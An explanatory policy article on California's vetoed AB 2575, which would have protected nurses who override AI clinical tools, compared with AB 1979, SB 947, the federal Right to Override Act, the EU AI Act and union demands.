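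An earlier, stronger version of the bill would have barred employers from using technology to replace or limit professional judgement, and would have required hospitals to give staff and patients detailed information about each tool. Ortega agreed in April to remove the ban and the disclosures to patients. By June the bill required hospitals to give staff information only on request, according to the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (2026). The final version required no disclosure.

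The final text of the bill also covered fewer tools than the April amendments, which had included scores from ordinary statistical models. It applied only to AI systems that can "infer" how to produce an output. A sepsis alert that only counts abnormal vital signs might not have been covered, even if a hospital strictly required nurses to follow the alert.

### The hospitals' objection

Hospitals, health insurers and technology groups opposed the bill, as did the California Medical Association, which represents doctors. David Simon of the California Hospital Association told Capitol Weekly that a clinician who overrode a tool and harmed a patient would be "insulated from remedial actions". Ortega replied that nurses must still meet the standard of care, the level of care a competent professional would give in the same situation.

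The California Hospital Association's letter to senators, *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), said the bill would give workers "unrestrained authority" to override a tool without review, and that a hospital could face liability for correcting a clinician's mistake through peer review or discipline. If so, a few careless staff could keep ignoring useful warnings. This concern is plausible, since Angelova and colleagues found that bail judges made poor overrides.

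But under the text, workers still had a duty to meet the standard of care, and an employer could discipline a nurse who failed to do so. If she dismissed a sepsis alert without looking at the patient, the hospital could have punished her for not looking. If she examined the patient, recorded a sensible reason and called the doctor, but the patient turned out to have sepsis, the hospital would have found it much harder to punish her.

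The two sides' real disagreement was over the second case. A hospital may want to discourage any override that ends badly, because managers can see the outcome more easily than the quality of the reasoning. But a nurse's reasonable decision can still turn out badly, so punishing her for the outcome would discourage good overrides along with bad ones. After the veto, the California Hospital Association's *AB 2575* described the bill as prohibiting action against a worker "even when a patient is harmed". This is true if the override was the employer's only reason for acting, but it leaves out the employer's power to punish substandard care.

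Opponents had a stronger point about the range of tools that earlier versions covered. TechNet and two other industry groups said the bill could apply to note-taking and scheduling software, and that a ban on replacing judgement might discourage the use of programs that find tumours in scans. Sarah Rahman, a doctor who helps manage technology at Highland Hospital in Oakland, agreed with the bill's purpose but worried about the paperwork it would create if it treated low-risk and high-risk tools alike. The final version largely dealt with these complaints by dropping the ban and the disclosures and by excluding tasks such as booking appointments.

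### The votes and the veto

The bill nearly failed before it reached Newsom. The Assembly passed it by 48 votes to 15 in May, but on 28 August it got 18 votes in the 40-member Senate, three short of a majority. Ten senators voted against it and 12 didn't vote, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2575* (2026). The Senate agreed to reconsider the bill and passed it on 31 August after further amendments. The Assembly then approved the Senate's changes by 51 to 16.

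In his veto message, Newsom objected that the Labor Commissioner would have to decide questions about clinical standards that were beyond the office's expertise, according to Azra Bihorac's essay *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026). He did not mention the limit on the superseding-cause defence, so his view of it is unknown.

Legislators had tried to meet this objection in the final text, which required the commissioner to decide only whether the employer had retaliated, not whether the worker had met the standard of care. Licensing boards and courts kept their authority over the quality of care.

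That division would have been hard to maintain. Suppose a hospital suspends a nurse after she overrides an alert, but says it suspended her for examining the patient badly. One obvious way to test that explanation is to check whether the examination really was bad, which is a clinical question. The commissioner could look at other evidence, such as whether the hospital suspended nurses who made similar mistakes while following alerts, but a small ward might have no comparable cases. A future bill could meet Newsom's concern by having the nursing board advise the commissioner, which the veto didn't rule out.

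Cost may have been another concern, although Bihorac's account of the message doesn't mention it. Before the final amendments, the Labor Commissioner's office estimated that enforcement would cost $3 million to $7 million a year.

National Nurses United said in a statement carried by Targeted News Service that the veto gave hospitals "a green light" to discipline nurses who override unsafe AI. This overstates the effect, because the veto left in place a California law that bars hospitals from retaliating against staff who report patient safety concerns. A nurse who reports a faulty alert therefore has some protection, but it is less clear that the law protects a nurse for overriding one.

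### A duty to preserve judgement and protection for using it

AB 1979, the law that Newsom did sign, puts a duty on institutions. Its main requirement, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), is that hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices take "reasonable steps" to ensure that licensed professionals can still use independent judgement when software informs a patient's care. They also may not let AI perform on its own any clinical task that the law reserves for licensed professionals. Licensing boards can seek a court order against violations, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1979*.

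This law also began with a stricter rule. In April the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed requiring facilities to ensure that no clinical decision was based solely on a system's output. Hospitals were still asking for changes in May, Farouk told Assembly members in *AB 1979* (2026). They became neutral after legislators amended the bill, according to the California Hospital Association's *AB 1979*.

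Requiring hospitals to preserve nurses' judgement does not necessarily protect a nurse who is punished for using it. Suppose a hospital allows overrides, provides a working override button and trains nurses to use it. A nurse overrides an alert, and the next week her manager moves her to night shifts. The hospital can argue that it took reasonable steps, because she was able to use her judgement and did. Under AB 2575 she could have complained to the Labor Commissioner about the move, but AB 1979 gives her no such specific remedy.

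A nurse could still argue that a hospital that punishes overrides hasn't taken reasonable steps to preserve judgement. If licensing boards or courts accepted this argument, AB 1979 would do some of what AB 2575 was meant to do. But a nurse who has lost shifts needs a quick decision about her own job, and a board's order against the hospital might not restore them.

An advantage of the duty over a protection is that it doesn't depend on a worker coming forward. A board could act against a hospital whose software has no override button even if every nurse is too nervous to complain. The two approaches would have worked well together, which is presumably why the California Nurses Association sponsored both.

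Newsom also signed SB 947, which bars employers from relying only on AI when they discipline or dismiss someone, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). He had vetoed a similar bill, SB 7, a year earlier because he considered it too broad, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025).

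SB 947 requires a human to make decisions about discipline, but that person can still punish a nurse for disagreeing with an algorithm. The law could help a nurse if software counted her overrides and automatically issued a warning, but not if a manager read the same count and decided to issue the warning.

### The federal Right to Override Act

The *Right to Override Act* (S. 2997, U.S. Senate, 2025) would give health workers broader protection than AB 2575. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the bill on 9 October 2025, and it went to the Senate's health committee. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

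| | AB 2575 (final version) | Right to Override Act |
|---|---|---|
| Workers covered | Those providing direct patient care | Licensed, registered or certified professionals, including some at insurers |
| Tools covered | AI systems that aid clinical decisions | Machine-learning systems and those based on clinical guidelines |
| Ban on punishing overrides | If the override is the sole reason | If the employer acts because of the override |
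| Records of overrides | No limits | No sharing of data that identify a worker |
| Training and staff committee | None | Both required |
| Blaming the worker in court | Bars the superseding-cause defence | No equivalent rule |
| Enforcement | Labor Commissioner | Federal agencies and private lawsuits |

The U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act* lists the penalties it would forbid, including dismissal, a worse schedule, a lost promotion and a bad performance review. This would make indirect punishment harder, since a manager who moved a nurse to nights would have to show that the override wasn't the reason. Fines for retaliation could reach $76,987 for each violation, and $769,870 for repeated ones. Workers could also sue, and the possible remedies include damages of $5,000 to $20,000 for each forbidden penalty.

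Its coverage of insurers could have mattered to naviHealth's care coordinators, since a bad review for seeking extra days could count as a forbidden penalty. The company might reply that it judged them on their total results, not on any particular override. AB 2575 would probably not have helped them, because they reviewed patients' coverage rather than providing direct care.

The limit on records is the most unusual provision. Hospitals would have to adopt a policy against sharing data about overrides by a named professional, or by a group small enough for its members to be identified. They could make exceptions to inform a patient or to share data for a lawsuit or investigation. The limit could make nurses less afraid to use their judgement.

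It could also make bad judgement harder to correct. A manager needs to know which nurse on a ward repeatedly dismisses good alerts, and a hospital that wants others to learn from its best nurses needs to be able to identify them. The bill doesn't define "sharing", so it is unclear whether a supervisor could look at the data. A hospital could still study overrides by tool or by type of patient, which would be enough to discover, for example, that a sepsis alert is repeatedly wrong for people with leukaemia. A better compromise might let a small clinical panel see individual records but bar their use in pay and performance reviews.

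The bill would also require each employer to set up a committee with at least as many ordinary staff as managers and a place for any union. The committee would meet at least four times a year and suggest improvements, which the employer would have to review but could reject.

### The European Union's rules

The European Union's AI Act also requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse their output. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk systems include many AI medical devices and systems used to triage emergency patients, so the rules are likely to cover many sepsis models.

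Under the original timetable, these duties were to apply to emergency triage systems from August 2026 and to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest.

The act's right to authority gives a nurse more than AB 1979 explicitly does, because a hospital would break the rule if it asked her to oversee a system but never let her override it. However, the act doesn't specifically forbid employers from punishing her for a particular override, so it is closer to California's duty to preserve judgement than to the protection that Newsom vetoed.

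The EU does protect overrides in work organised through apps, such as ride-hailing and delivery. Under its Platform Work Directive, companies must have enough staff to oversee the automated systems that manage their workers. These staff must have the authority to override automated decisions, and the companies may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise mistreat them for doing their job. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put this into national law.

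The directive therefore combines the authority to override with protection for using it, as the California Nurses Association wanted for health care. But it covers only overrides of decisions about workers, such as the automatic suspension of a delivery driver. It does not protect a hospital nurse who overrides a sepsis alert, because her decision is about a patient. The directive is useful to nurses mainly as a precedent, because it shows that legislators can protect overrides without giving overseers unlimited discretion.

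### Override as a union demand

Unions made protection for overrides part of a wider campaign. They pressed Newsom to sign nine bills on AI in 2026 and said his decisions would affect their support if he ran for president. He signed seven and vetoed two, both on health care, according to *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026).

Limits on hospitals' use of AI were among the demands of the nearly 15,000 nurses who went on strike in New York City in January 2026. A union contract can achieve some of what AB 2575 was meant to do. Many contracts already require employers to have a good reason for discipline and let nurses take disputes to an independent arbitrator. A clause could add that a reasonable override, with a recorded explanation, is never grounds for punishment. The arbitrator could hear evidence from experienced nurses, which would partly address Newsom's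 concern about expertise. However, the clause would protect only the staff it covers, so nurses without a union would benefit most from a law.

The unions were partly trying to protect jobs. In National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*, Lorena Gonzalez, who leads California's labour federation, said AB 2575 would ensure that AI tools "do not replace our jobs". This concern gives unions a reason to defend overrides whether or not they improve care, though it doesn't make the argument about patients wrong. Hospitals have a financial reason to oppose overrides, since software that lets fewer or less experienced nurses do the same work would save them money.

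AB 1979 may matter more to nurses' bargaining position than AB 2575, the bill they lost. AB 1979 makes licensed nurses harder to replace because it bars AI from independently doing work that requires a licence. AB 2575 would have protected nurses' control over decisions that hospitals still needed them to make. A hospital can comply with AB 1979 by keeping a nurse at the bedside, even if she hesitates to disagree with the AI's recommendation.
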